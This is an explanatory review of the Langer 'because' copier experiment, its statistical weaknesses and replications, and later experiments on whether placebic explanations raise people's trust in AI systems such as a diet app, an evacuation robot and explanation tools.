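Accounts of the experiment often leave out the second row of the table. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did so in a 2003 article based on his Nobel lecture, writing that people rejected requests without a reason and accepted almost any statement that had the form of an explanation. *Generalization and truth* (2009), by the linguist Mark Liberman, checks this claim against the data. People who heard no reason agreed 37.5% of the time, and 60% of the time if the favour was small. Those who heard the placebic reason agreed half of the time, and only 24% of the time if the favour was big.

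In February 2024, CNBC ran an article headlined "Using this 1 word more often can make you 50% more influential". It drew on *Magic Words*, a book by the marketing professor Jonah Berger, who attributes the result to "the power of the word" rather than to the reason. The statistician Andrew Gelman responded in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). He pointed out that the placebic reason raised agreement across all participants from 37.5% to 50%, an increase of a third. The increase exceeds 50% only in the first row of the table, where agreement rose from 60% to 93%.

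The omission changes the advice readers take away. Among the 74 of 120 participants who were asked for a big favour, an empty reason did not increase compliance. Yet Lifehacker, a website of practical tips, recommends giving a reason whenever you ask for a favour, "no matter what it is". People are also more likely to look for a persuasive phrase when they want a big favour than when they want to copy five pages.

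The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Decisions Made on Autopilot?* (2018), a short brief for staff, uses the study more sensibly. It asks supervisors to look out for officers who act on "autopilot" and encourage them to treat each person on probation individually, which is good advice regardless of the copier experiment.

### How much rests on five people

Nine of the 15 people who heard no reason agreed (60%), compared with 14 of the 15 who heard the placebic reason (93%), a difference of five people. With groups this small, the true rates could be very different. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples, is 36% to 80% for the group that heard no reason and 70% to 99% for the group that heard the placebic one. The interval for the difference is about 3 to 58 percentage points, so the empty reason may have had an enormous effect or hardly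 any.

Whether the difference is statistically significant depends on the test. Gelman's approximate calculation puts it just over two standard errors from zero, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Fisher's exact test, a cautious method designed for small tables, gives a probability of 0.08 for a difference at least this extreme if the wording had no effect. With 9 of 15 in the first group, only 15 of 15 in the second would have met the threshold on this test.

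Langer and colleagues didn't separately compare a placebic (empty) reason with no reason. They had predicted that a placebic reason and a real one would work equally well for a small favour, so they combined those two groups and compared them with the group that heard no reason. In the combined group, 29 of 31 people complied, compared with 9 of 15 who heard no reason. The difference was significant in their analysis and is also significant by Fisher's test (p ≈ 0.01). The experiment is therefore better evidence that giving a reason helped than that giving an empty one did.

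It is also weak evidence that an empty reason works as well as a real one. Agreement was nearly identical in those two groups, but the interval for the difference extends more than 20 percentage points in either direction, and an equivalence test with any reasonable margin would fail. A real reason also had little room to do better, because 14 of the 15 people who heard an empty one agreed.

The evidence that people attend more to the reason when asked for a bigger favour is even less certain. The placebic reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points for a small favour and not at all for a big one. Gelman calculates a standard error of 19 points for the difference between these two effects, so the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 70. The researchers' main analysis showed effects of the wording, the size of the favour and the experimenter, but they reported no significant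 interaction between wording and size.

The design adds to the uncertainty. The size of the favour was not fully random because it depended on how many pages the participant had brought. People with many pages were more likely to be asked for a small favour, and they may have differed in other ways from people with few. Liberman suspects that the participants were a mixture of students, professors and office staff, whose copying jobs and time pressure would have differed. The requests were made by a woman who didn't know the hypothesis and a man who did, and participants agreed more often when the woman asked. The researchers found no sign that this changed the effect of the wording, although a study of this size could easily have missed such a change.

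### A habit with a price limit

Langer and colleagues explain their results by "mindlessness", meaning that people can do something that looks thoughtful without attending to the details that matter. After hundreds of requests for favours, a person has learned that a request normally comes with a reason and that one normally says yes. The researchers write this habit as the rule "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply", and anything with the form of a reason can serve as Reason Y.

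If people consider the content of the request, the placebic reason should work no better than no reason, because they learn nothing from "because I have to make copies". People who follow the rule notice only that there is a reason, so the placebic reason should work as well as a real one. The researchers expected people to follow the rule for small favours but to consider the content for big ones, because the prospect of a long wait gives them a motive to do so. The observed percentages match both predictions closely, although chance could have produced much of that match.

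In a later article, *Matters of mind* (1992), Langer describes mindlessness as relying too heavily on distinctions drawn in the past, and so missing what is new about a situation. On this view, the people at the copier were not stupid or generally inattentive, and may have been thinking about their own work. The 1978 paper acknowledges that participants might have been thinking about something other than what the researchers considered relevant, and that no available method could rule this out.

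### A pointless questionnaire and a memo to nowhere

The same paper reports two more experiments, which tested whether people also respond to the form of written messages. Neither experiment involved a reason, real or empty, so they are relevant to mindlessness in general rather than to the word "because".

In the first, the researchers posted a pointless five-question survey to 40 people from the Manhattan telephone directory and 40 physicians from the Yellow Pages. One question asked whether forests or playgrounds were more enjoyable places to spend time. The covering letter either requested or demanded a reply, and was either signed or unsigned. The researchers assumed that signed requests and unsigned demands are the usual forms, and that physicians, who presumably get more mail of this kind, would respond to those forms out of habit.

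Among the physicians, 55% returned the survey when the letter had a usual form and 32% when it did not. Among the people from the telephone directory, 20% returned it when the letter had a usual form and 37% when it did not. As the researchers had predicted, the physicians who got a usual form replied significantly more often than everyone else combined. But the researchers had expected the form to make no difference to the directory group, and they explained the reversal only after seeing it. They suggested that office workers might be used to signed demands and unsigned requests from their bosses. This is possible, but it needs a new test because the explanation could fit either result.

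For the second experiment, the researchers therefore first checked what kind of memo secretaries usually received. They collected 83 memos from the wastepaper baskets of 20 secretaries at the Graduate Center and found that 68% were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo in one of four forms, containing only an instruction to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who got an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who got one of the other forms.

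This test is cleverer than the survey because the researchers had measured the habit instead of guessing it. But the difference between 90% and 60% is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.08. It is also doubtful that the secretaries returned the memo mindlessly. They had no reason to know that the room was imaginary, returning the paper took a few seconds, and ignoring an instruction from somewhere in the administration could have caused trouble. Even with the less familiar forms, 60% complied, which suggests that many of them simply did what somebody at work had asked.

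### "I feel really sick"

The main published challenge is Valerie Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), which reports three experiments at copying machines and a fourth with students. If people respond to any reason in the same way, a bad reason should work as well as a good one. Folkes compared reasons within the asker's control, such as "because I don't want to wait", with reasons beyond it, such as "because I feel really sick". In the first experiment, with 82 people, fewer agreed after hearing the controllable reason, so they had evidently listened to what came after "because".

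In the second and third experiments, which had 42 and 96 participants, controllable reasons again led to less agreement, this time compared with the requests Langer and colleagues had used. Neither experiment replicated the 1978 results. In the fourth, Folkes gave 69 students instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests, and she took their pattern of answers as further evidence that people process such requests in depth.

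Folkes's results count more against a strong version of the mindlessness account, in which the content of the reason makes no difference, than against a weaker one, in which people may notice a rude reason but still let an empty one pass. "I don't want to wait" is not empty, because it tells the listener that the asker puts their own convenience first. The failure to reproduce the original results is a more direct problem for the account, although Folkes called her work a partial replication and her experiments were also small.

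Langer and colleagues replied in print that nothing in her results changed their position: "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not." Gelman thinks this position is reasonable but much weaker than the lesson most people have drawn from the study. It also makes the account harder to test, because any failed replication can be explained by saying that the participants were paying attention, unless there is a way to predict when they will be. The size of the favour was supposed to predict this, but the statistical evidence for its effect is the least certain in the experiment.

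Key and colleagues (2009) looked at individual differences. People may well vary in how readily they accept an empty reason, and a group average would hide this. But showing that an effect varies between people usually takes a larger sample than showing that it exists, so studies like this can't resolve the uncertainty about the original result.

A large replication with the original wordings is needed, but none appears to exist. Gelman looked for replications in 2024 and found only Folkes's, even though other publications had cited the 1978 paper more than 1,500 times. An empty reason would still be useful if it raised agreement to a small favour from 60% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, an experimenter would need about 150 people for each wording, ten times as many as Langer and colleagues had. Few people now queue at copiers, but the experiment would work with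 any small favour that strangers ask of each other.

### Asking for money after a fright

A Polish experiment used the same three kinds of request in a different setting. The psychologist Dariusz Dolinski, who published the research with Ryszard Nawrat in 1998, describes it in *Techniques of Social Influence* (2016). The researchers approached people who had just crossed a street illegally and asked them for money. Some of these jaywalkers had heard a whistle like a police officer's and then discovered that no officer was there. Dolinski and Nawrat thought the sudden relief would leave people briefly unable to think clearly.

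In the placebic request, the collectors asked for money "because we have to collect as much money as possible". In the request with a real reason, they used nearly the same clause but also named a student organisation and explained that the money would pay for a holiday camp for disabled children. The table shows the share of people who donated without asking questions and the share who asked for more information. The book doesn't report how many people asked questions after hearing the real reason.

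| | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No whistle: gave money | 11.3% | 15.1% | 58.5% |
| No whistle: asked for information | 49% | 57% | – |
| Whistle: gave money | 38.7% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Whistle: asked for information | 20% | 8% | – |

People who had not heard the whistle were hardly more generous after an empty reason than after none, but far more generous after a real one. Both reasons contained the word "because", so the word by itself did little. People also seem to have noticed that the empty reason lacked something, since more than half of those who got it asked what the money was for. Donation rates were low partly because the researchers did not count anyone who asked a question first as a spontaneous donor.

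After the whistle, the placebic reason worked about as well as the real one, and almost nobody questioned it. This result is the closest match to the original finding. Unlike in the copier experiment, the researchers recorded what people asked as well as whether they complied. The lack of questions is independent evidence that people were not thinking about the reason.

Dolinski argues that fear prepares a person to freeze or flee. When the danger vanishes, that plan becomes useless, and people respond automatically until they form a new one. Guilt about jaywalking might also make people generous, which could explain why donations rose after the whistle even when the collectors gave no reason. But guilt doesn't easily explain why adding an empty reason doubled those donations.

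The experiment therefore supports the idea that people can accept an empty reason when they are not thinking, but it also suggests that this may require a special state of mind. Langer and colleagues had expected mindlessness to be common in everyday life, and perhaps the normal way people deal with each other, but Dolinski and Nawrat had to scare people to produce it. A defender of the original account could reply that giving money to a stranger is costly enough to make anyone attentive, but the average gifts were only about 0.3 to 1.7 złoty, so people would comply mindlessly only with requests that cost them very little.

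### Being polite, or filling in the gap

Even if the copier result is real, people may have understood that the reason was empty and agreed anyway. Liberman suggests that the placebic reason was so odd that people may have agreed out of pity or amusement, or to avoid an argument. Letting a stranger copy five pages delays someone with 30 pages to copy by only a minute or so. Refusing could lead to an awkward conversation, and the strange reason would probably make it more awkward. Length could also have played a part, since the request without a reason was shorter and may have sounded abrupt.

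Another possibility is that the placebic reason was not quite empty. The "have to" in "I have to make copies" suggests an obligation, so a listener could reasonably think the copies were needed soon. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people normally assume that what others say is relevant to the conversation, and interpret it accordingly. If the stranger meant only that they wanted to use the copier, the remark would be irrelevant as a reason for going first, so a cooperative listener would conclude that the request was somewhat urgent. Lifehacker's account includes a simpler version of this idea, in which people hear "because" and assume that the asker must have a good reason.

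All of these readings fit the difference between small and big favours. A vague hint of urgency may be enough to justify a short wait but not a long one, and people would rather have an awkward conversation than wait a long time. The pattern that Langer and colleagues took as the mark of mindlessness could also come from people who listened, drew a weak conclusion about the stranger's needs and weighed it against the inconvenience. An experimenter could get closer to an answer by asking participants immediately afterwards why they thought the stranger wanted to go first. Participants who had inferred a need should be able to name it, while those who had responded only to the form of the request would have to make one up.

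The copier experiment could not have isolated the effect of the word "because". *Say the magic word?* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the two versions of the request that gave a reason were also the two that used the word. Separating the effect of the word from that of the reason would have required a request such as "I have to make copies. May I use the xerox machine?", which gives the same reason without "because". Neither Langer and colleagues nor Dolinski and Nawrat included such a request.

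Doing a favour is also different from accepting a claim. The people at the copier had to decide whether to wait, and they could agree without believing anything in particular. Someone who gets advice from software has to judge whether it is correct, and has no stranger to pity or offend. Researchers who later used the three wordings to test AI systems, including a nutrition app, were therefore asking a new question that can't be answered with the 1978 percentages.

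## Do people trust an AI system as much when its explanation says nothing?

People may trust an AI system as much when its explanation says nothing, at least when little is at stake, but few experiments have tested this directly. In the first such experiment, people who used a diet app with placebic (empty) explanations trusted it almost as much as people who got fuller ones, though each group had only ten members. In a simulated emergency, a robot that gave an empty reason persuaded hardly more people to follow it than a robot that simply asked. Studies with larger samples have compared human and machine decision-makers, but they have not established that an empty reason works better from a person than from a machine.

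### A diet plan for somebody's mother

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) adapted the copier experiment to a phone app that recommends meals. They chose a diet app to match the experiment's small favour, because a poor choice of lunch does little harm. They also cite the researcher Adrian Weller's worry that companies might use empty explanations "to soothe users".

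The 30 participants were Germans aged 22 to 43 with a background in IT. Each planned meals for an imaginary mother, a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kilograms in three months. Salad was her least favorite food, and she preferred to eat something else if that didn't affect the result too much. Planning for another person kept the participants' own tastes out of the experiment. They entered the mother's details into an app and then planned her breakfast, lunch and dinner, choosing each from one recommended meal and two alternatives. The recommended lunch was a salad. The app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so the researchers decided what it recommended.

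Ten people used the app without explanations, ten with placebic explanations and ten with what the researchers called "real" explanations. The table paraphrases the texts.

| Where the text appeared | Placebic version | "Real" version |
|---|---|---|
| Request for details | The algorithm needs them | The algorithm works out calorie and nutrient needs from them and builds a plan to reach the goal |
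| Age, weight and height | The algorithm takes them into account | The algorithm uses them to calculate figures such as body mass index and minimum calorie intake |
| Diet goal | The algorithm can then adjust the plan | The algorithm can then take the goal into account for the plan and its nutritional values |
| Choice of meals | The recommended meal will give the best result because the algorithm calculated it | The recommended meal will give the best result because its calories and nutrients come from the personal details |

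The "real" version also showed how certain the system was of a recommendation. Apart from that figure, the two versions are fairly similar. The texts about the diet goal are nearly the same, and none of the "real" texts explains why the salad was better than the other two lunches. If people trusted the app about equally with either version, this may be because the "real" explanations were not very informative.

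### Ten people in each group

Afterwards, the participants rated statements about the app on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the median rating, calculated from the published counts, and the number of people out of ten who agreed or strongly agreed.

| Statement | No explanation | Placebic | "Real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm provides truthful information | 3 (3 agreed) | 4 (10) | 4 (8) |
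| The information is believable | 4 (6) | 4 (9) | 4 (10) |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3 (3) | 4 (8) | 4 (9) |
| The algorithm helps me achieve my goals | 3 (4) | 4 (6) | 4 (9) |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 3 (2) | 4 (9) | 5 (10) |
| I understood how the app processed the data | 3 (2) | 4 (8) | 4 (6) |

Eiband and colleagues ran no statistical tests on these results because the groups were so small, but some of the differences are still large. Two of the ten people without an explanation said they trusted the algorithm, compared with nine of the ten who had a placebic one (p ≈ 0.005 by Fisher's exact test). This p-value overstates the evidence a little because it comes from one of the two widest gaps in the table. Still, the app's placebic texts probably did raise stated trust.

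It is much less certain whether the placebic explanations raised trust as much as the "real" ones. The two groups' medians are the same on most statements, but on the most direct one, about trusting the algorithm, the median is 4 in the placebic group and 5 in the "real" group. Three people in the placebic group strongly agreed with that statement, compared with six in the "real" group. Chance could easily produce that difference (p ≈ 0.37), but the study could also have missed a considerable effect, because groups of ten give a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is enormous (Cohen's d of about 1.3). The researchers concluded that placebic explanations "may" produce similar levels of trust and called for larger studies.

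In the last row of the table, more people agreed that they had understood how the app worked after placebic texts than after "real" ones, although four of the six in the "real" group agreed strongly and nobody in the placebic group did. The app had no algorithm, so nobody in either group can have understood how it worked.

### Who chose the salad

After the app gave its advice on lunch, none of the ten people in the group without explanations chose the salad, and all ten said they rejected it because the mother disliked it. Four of the ten people with placebic explanations chose it, as did four of the ten with "real" ones.

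The difference between none out of ten and four out of ten is not significant (p ≈ 0.09, two-sided Fisher's test). Combining the two groups that got explanations gives eight out of 20 against none out of ten, with a p-value of about 0.03. As with the copier experiment, the evidence that giving some explanation matters is stronger than the evidence that giving an empty one does. The identical counts of four also don't prove that the two kinds of text worked equally well, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 37 percentage points in either direction.

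The participants also explained their choices, and their answers suggest that the placebic text wasn't entirely empty. The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they gave the recommendation more weight than her tastes. Three others said they knew that, according to the algorithm, the salad would give a better result, but they did not want to ignore her preferences. These seven people had evidently read the claim that the recommended meal would give the best result. The claim was relevant because the mother was willing to give up salad only if she would still make nearly as much progress. Nothing in the text supported the claim, but a person who believes an app's claim about nutrition is responding to its content as well as to the form of a reason.

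The last three people in the placebic group said the information was not enough to justify overriding the mother's wishes. They noticed what was missing, as did the Polish jaywalkers who asked what the money was for.

In the "real" group, the four who chose the salad cited the system's high certainty. Five others rejected it despite the certainty, because the alternatives didn't seem much worse. The same number chose the salad in the other group, but they relied on a promise. A cleaner test would leave out both the promise and the certainty figure, and tell participants only that the app recommends the salad because the algorithm selected it.

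### A robot that has already got lost

Eiband and colleagues wanted to know whether placebic explanations would also work for high-risk decisions, such as those made with medical systems. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) studied a similar question in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. They paid 240 online workers in the United States $3 each to move through a simulated office building on a screen.

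A robot first led each participant to a meeting room by a roundabout route that included a figure of eight around some cubicles. The researchers wanted people to see that it made mistakes, and in pilot studies 64% had rated its guidance as bad. Then an emergency message appeared on the screen and a timer began to count down. The robot pointed to an exit on the right, while a crowd of animated people ran to the left. The exits were equally far away, but participants didn't know that.

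The robot displayed one of four messages, with wording based on the copier experiment. The researchers also used a group that had seen no message from the robot in an earlier study with the same simulation.

| The robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| None (earlier study) | 12% |
| Asks the person to follow | 22% |
| Asks, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| Asks, because it is an emergency robot | 32% |
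| Asks, because it knows the closest exit | 44% |

The placebic reason added three percentage points to the bare request, with a 95% confidence interval from about −12 to 18. According to the paper's abstract, explanations make people more likely to follow the robot "even if these messages are uninformative". That can only refer to the comparison with the 12% who saw no message, but the difference for the placebic reason wasn't significant there either. The researchers also hadn't randomly assigned people between the earlier study and the new one. They are more careful in their conclusion than in the abstract, and leave the effect of uninformative messages to future work.

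The message about the closest exit persuaded significantly more people to follow the robot than the bare request did. It also persuaded more people than the placebic reason, 44% compared with 25%. Nayyar and colleagues found no significant difference between those two groups, but their test also distinguished people who followed the crowd from people who went elsewhere. A simpler test of how many followed the robot gives a p-value of about 0.03, uncorrected for multiple comparisons. Content therefore seems to have mattered here, though the evidence is not overwhelming.

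The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the empty reason, such as an increase from 22% to 30%, which in a real building would send many more people towards the robot's exit. With about 60 people per message, it had an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the rate rose to roughly 46%, which is more than the informative message achieved.

People could already see that the machine was a robot, so "Because I am a robot" gave them no new information. It may also have reminded them why they should not follow a machine that had just led them in circles. The diet app's placebic texts did not have this drawback, because nobody had seen the app make a mistake.

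A second experiment, with 116 people, compared the short message about the closest exit with a long one about the emergency, the robot's training and its camera. 39% of people followed the robot after the long message and 42% after the short one, so the extra detail had no visible benefit. It apparently delayed people by about 7.5 seconds, but the published statistics for the delay are inconsistent. The paper reports a p-value of 0.004, but its t-value of 2.04 with 29 degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05.

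The survey alone would have suggested that more people relied on the robot. After the first experiment, 47% said they had chosen to use its guidance, but only about 31% had ended up in the corridor leading to its exit. Some may have started following the robot and then changed their minds or run out of time.

### Does it matter who gives the reason?

The request at the copier came from a person, and people may expect reasons from a person that they don't expect from software. Two larger experiments used placebic explanations and varied who or what supposedly made a decision.

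Liu's *In AI We Trust?* (2021) had 491 people use a website presented as an AI system. It either detected fake news or assessed their personality, and it gave no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. In half of the conditions the AI followed rules written by people, and in the other half it had learned its rules from data. People had less of a sense of dealing with another social being (social presence) when they used the machine-learning version, which made them more uncertain and reduced their trust. Transparency reduced uncertainty and increased trust for both types of AI, but in different ways.

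The experiment compares AI systems that use human-made rules with AI systems that use machine-made rules, so it can't show how people respond to an empty reason from a human decision-maker. The overall benefit of transparency also doesn't establish that the placebic explanations were as good as the real ones, because it could come mostly from the real ones.

In *Something's Fishy About It* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, some participants judged a human. The 384 participants saw a news website where a moderator, supposedly either a person or an AI, had deleted readers' comments. The site gave no explanation, a placebic one or a real one, and the remaining comments either matched the participant's own opinion or opposed it. The researchers then measured how strongly participants suspected political motives.

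When the site gave no explanation, people suspected the AI moderator more than the human one. They also suspected it more when the remaining comments went against their own views. In this experiment, a real explanation reduced suspicion compared with no explanation, but only if the moderator was an AI.

The finding concerns real explanations, so it isn't evidence that an empty reason would have reassured people about the AI. A reader who suspects political bias wants to know what rule the deleted comments broke, and an empty reason doesn't name one. Both experiments were also too small to detect small differences reliably, though large enough for medium-sized ones. Lee and colleagues had about 64 people for each combination of moderator and explanation, and Liu had about 82 for each combination of AI type and explanation.

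Other research on moderation finds no general preference for human or machine sources. In an experiment reported in *When AI moderates online content* (2022), 676 participants trusted AI as much as humans overall to moderate hate speech and suicidal thoughts. Their trust depended on whether the word "AI" made them think of machines as accurate and impartial or as unable to understand what a person means. Letting users give feedback to the algorithm also increased trust, because it gave them a sense of control. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* describes a Cornell University experiment on a mock social network. Participants questioned an AI moderator more than a human one, but only when it was unclear whether a comment was harassment.

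Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a newer experiment on fact-checking, *When an AI Says It Is False*. They showed 291 American adults social media posts that either a human or an AI had supposedly checked. According to the Bellisario College of Communications at Pennsylvania State University, the label on a false post cited contradicting evidence, pointed out suspicious wording or gave no explanation. Trust depended on how strongly the interface triggered a positive "machine heuristic", the belief that machines are objective and accurate.

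This suggests another interpretation of the diet app results. Each of the app's four placebic texts mentions "the algorithm", which doesn't explain why the salad is better but may remind readers that a computer did the calculation. Participants with an IT background might well find that reassuring. If so, the texts raised trust through what people already believed about algorithms, and a sentence with "because" but no mention of an algorithm would raise it less. An experimenter could test this by comparing the two kinds of text.

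### Trust experiments since 2025

Few recent experiments compare people's trust after placebic and informative explanations. Many still compare an explanation with none and lack a placebo control. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), for example, participants used AI systems that assessed loan applications, and rated their trust in them from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with one adapted to the context and 4.22 with an interactive one.

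The step from no explanation to a basic one is the largest, with an effect size of nearly 0.8, but a placebic text might have the same effect. The later steps compare one explanation with another, so the presence of text can't account for them, although users may just enjoy an interactive system more. Novices responded most to whether there was an explanation at all, so an empty one might work best on them. Only a group given placebic explanations could confirm that.

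Explanations had less influence in two studies of predictive policing, where software forecasts crime and a mistake can send officers after the wrong people. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports that no type of explanation made people's trust more appropriate, though one type, which the researchers call hybrid, raised stated trust in the first study. The studies show that an explanation can raise trust in a high-stakes system without helping people judge it. They don't test empty explanations, because the ones they used had content.

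Lukassen and colleagues included placebic texts in their 2026 electricity-forecast experiments, but they used language models instead of human readers. The models' average confidence in their own judgments, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a written explanation, 3.90 with a placebic one and 3.95 with a real one. They conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, drives the increase. This conclusion is too strong, since the difference between placebic texts and none was only 0.09 points and just missed significance (p = 0.051). A language model's confidence rating is also a doubtful measure of a person's trust. Shymanski and colleagues used human readers in their 2025 experiment on Social Security advice and found them about as satisfied with placebic explanations as with informative ones, but satisfaction is not the same as trust.

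Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm merely because they believed they could look up an explanation of it, even if they never did. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of empowerment, and report that the false sense of understanding can lead people to rely on the algorithm without good reason. So some of people's trust in a system that offers an explanation probably has little to do with what the explanation contains.

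### Why an empty reason might work in one place and fail in another

The results for the diet app and the evacuation robot fit the idea behind the copier experiment, that people accept an empty reason when little depends on it and look more closely when a lot does. But the danger in the evacuation was simulated, so participants had nothing to lose by choosing the wrong corridor. Nayyar and colleagues had planned to repeat the test with physical robots, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented it. They predict that placebic reasons may have more influence on people under the pressure of a real evacuation. The idea behind the copier experiment implies the opposite, and no one has yet tested the two predictions against each other with an AI system.

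People's prior knowledge of the system may explain the difference better than the stakes do. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining the Unexplainable* that experiments on explanations and trust disagree partly because their tasks differ in how easily a user can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Users have little need of an explanation when they can check the answer themselves. Otherwise, they must rely on other signs, including how reasonable the explanation sounds.

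They tested the hard case with 162 people and a system that gave random answers. Half of its answers were wrong, but participants could not easily tell which. Those who saw misleading explanations trusted the system more, and changed their own answers to match it more often, than those who saw only its predictions. These explanations were not placebic, so the result may not apply to ones that are. However, the diet app's users were in a similar position, because they couldn't check whether the salad would help the mother lose more weight. The robot's followers couldn't check the exit either, but they had seen the robot get lost and could see a crowd running the other way, which made it harder for an empty reason to persuade them.

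The experiments also measured different things. The placebic texts did best when people only had to agree with a statement about trust. Choosing the salad meant going against the mother's wishes, and six of the ten people with placebic explanations refused, including some who had just learned that it would give the best result. Three-quarters of the people who read the placebic message did not follow the robot, which would have meant leaving the crowd. Part of the apparent conflict between the app and the robot would have disappeared if the researchers had asked the robot's users how much they trusted it, or had given the app's users a stronger reason to doubt its advice.

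## Do numbers and technical terms make an AI's explanation more trusted?

Numbers can make an AI seem more intelligent even to people who can't interpret them, but there is little evidence that they make people trust it more. No experiment appears to have tested unnecessary detail in AI explanations the way psychologists tested irrelevant neuroscience. Most researchers have instead varied the amount or format of relevant detail, which sometimes raises trust and sometimes makes people less likely to agree with the AI.

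### Three robots and a river of lava

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) asked people to imagine being space explorers trapped under a dome on another planet. Only a robot could fetch their food, which lay beyond a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. Participants watched videos of three robots succeeding and failing at this task. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them.

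One robot gave a reason for each move in everyday language. Another only announced the move, as in "I will move right". The third displayed unlabelled Q-values, which are a robot's estimates of how much reward each possible move will eventually bring. All three robots chose the move with the highest Q-value, but participants didn't know what the numbers were or which number belonged to which move.

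The numbers were therefore the most faithful of the three explanations, but they didn't explain why one move was better than another, even to a reader who knew the labels. The announcements were close to placebic, because people could already see where the robot was going. The reasons came from a program that had learned from human explanations to write something plausible, so they may not have been faithful.

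The participants were 96 students on an AI course at an American university and 83 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. They ranked the robots on five qualities, without ties, and explained their rankings. Overall, the robot that gave reasons did best, with odds of a higher ranking 5.5 times those of the announcing robot. The announcing robot's odds were 2.66 times those of the robot with numbers. The table shows which of these two less popular robots each group preferred.

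| Quality | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that it can do its task | No reliable difference | Announcements |
| Intelligence | Numbers | No reliable difference |
| Understandability | Announcements | Announcements |
| Friendliness | Announcements | Announcements |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | No reliable difference | Announcements |

The robot with numbers did better in only one of these ten comparisons. Confidence is the closest of the five qualities to trust, and neither group had more confidence in the robot with numbers than in the one that announced its moves.

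The two groups gave different reasons for being impressed by the numbers. Many of the students took them as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm, though all three robots used the same one. They also thought they could use the numbers to diagnose failures. One student said that, as an engineer, they wanted to fix things, and called numbers "concrete and objective". Some people without an AI background were impressed because they couldn't understand the numbers. "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent," one wrote. Others associated numbers with precision.

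Ehsan and colleagues call this "unwarranted faith in numbers" and compare it with the seductive allure effect. Ehsan and Riedl add in *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) that someone could exploit this faith by displaying manipulated numbers. The word "unwarranted" is a little harsh, because the students had recently taken exams on this kind of robot learning, and a few correctly worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number. But many others assumed the numbers meant something without working out what. Students with a little training were also swayed by irrelevant neuroscience.

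The study can't show that studying AI causes people to value numbers, because the two groups probably differed in other ways, such as familiarity with technology. It also doesn't test the effect of superfluous detail, because the numbers replaced the words instead of being added to them. The robot that gave reasons had another advantage, because it made jokes ("I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!") and people liked its personality.

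On four of the five qualities, people without an AI background showed no reliable preference for the robot that gave reasons over the one that only announced its actions. Some of them found it reassuring that the robot did what it had announced. However, with 83 people in this group, the study could have missed a modest preference, and the researchers ran no equivalence test.

### What the data scientists missed

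Data scientists need to find the faults in a model before anyone uses it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 people with machine-learning jobs at a large technology company look for such faults. Each participant received data from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two popular explanation tools.

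Six participants used a generalised additive model, or GAM. It predicts by adding up a separate contribution from each feature, such as age or education, so a chart can show exactly what each feature does. The other five used SHAP, which explains the predictions of an existing model. It divides the credit for a prediction among the features, using a method from game theory for sharing the gains from cooperation. The charts showed which features mattered most overall, how the prediction changed with a single feature, and how each feature contributed to the prediction for one person.

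The researchers had altered the data to include four common faults, and they asked two further questions about the limits of the data and the tools. They counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing the problem.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in badly | Replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
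| Duplicate categories | Listed federal employees under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| The same feature twice | Included education in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into wide bands, such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too little information | Asked how to improve the model on the basis of 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

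Most participants recognized the general limits, but no more than four noticed any given fault in the data. Participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

The charts showed the fault with ages as a sudden jump in the predictions at 38. One participant saw the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular. One didn't fully understand SHAP's scores but assumed that the tool showed them "for a reason". But two participants became sceptical when the charts didn't explain enough.

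Kaur and colleagues conclude that the charts led people to trust the tools too much. The comments support this, but the study had no group that looked for the faults without a tool, and such a group might have found even fewer of them.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw normal charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they responded to the charts' content as well as their presence. But the rearrangement made no significant difference to how reasonable participants found the explanations, how ready they thought the model was for use, or how often they voiced a suspicion. Across all conditions, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as ready for use.

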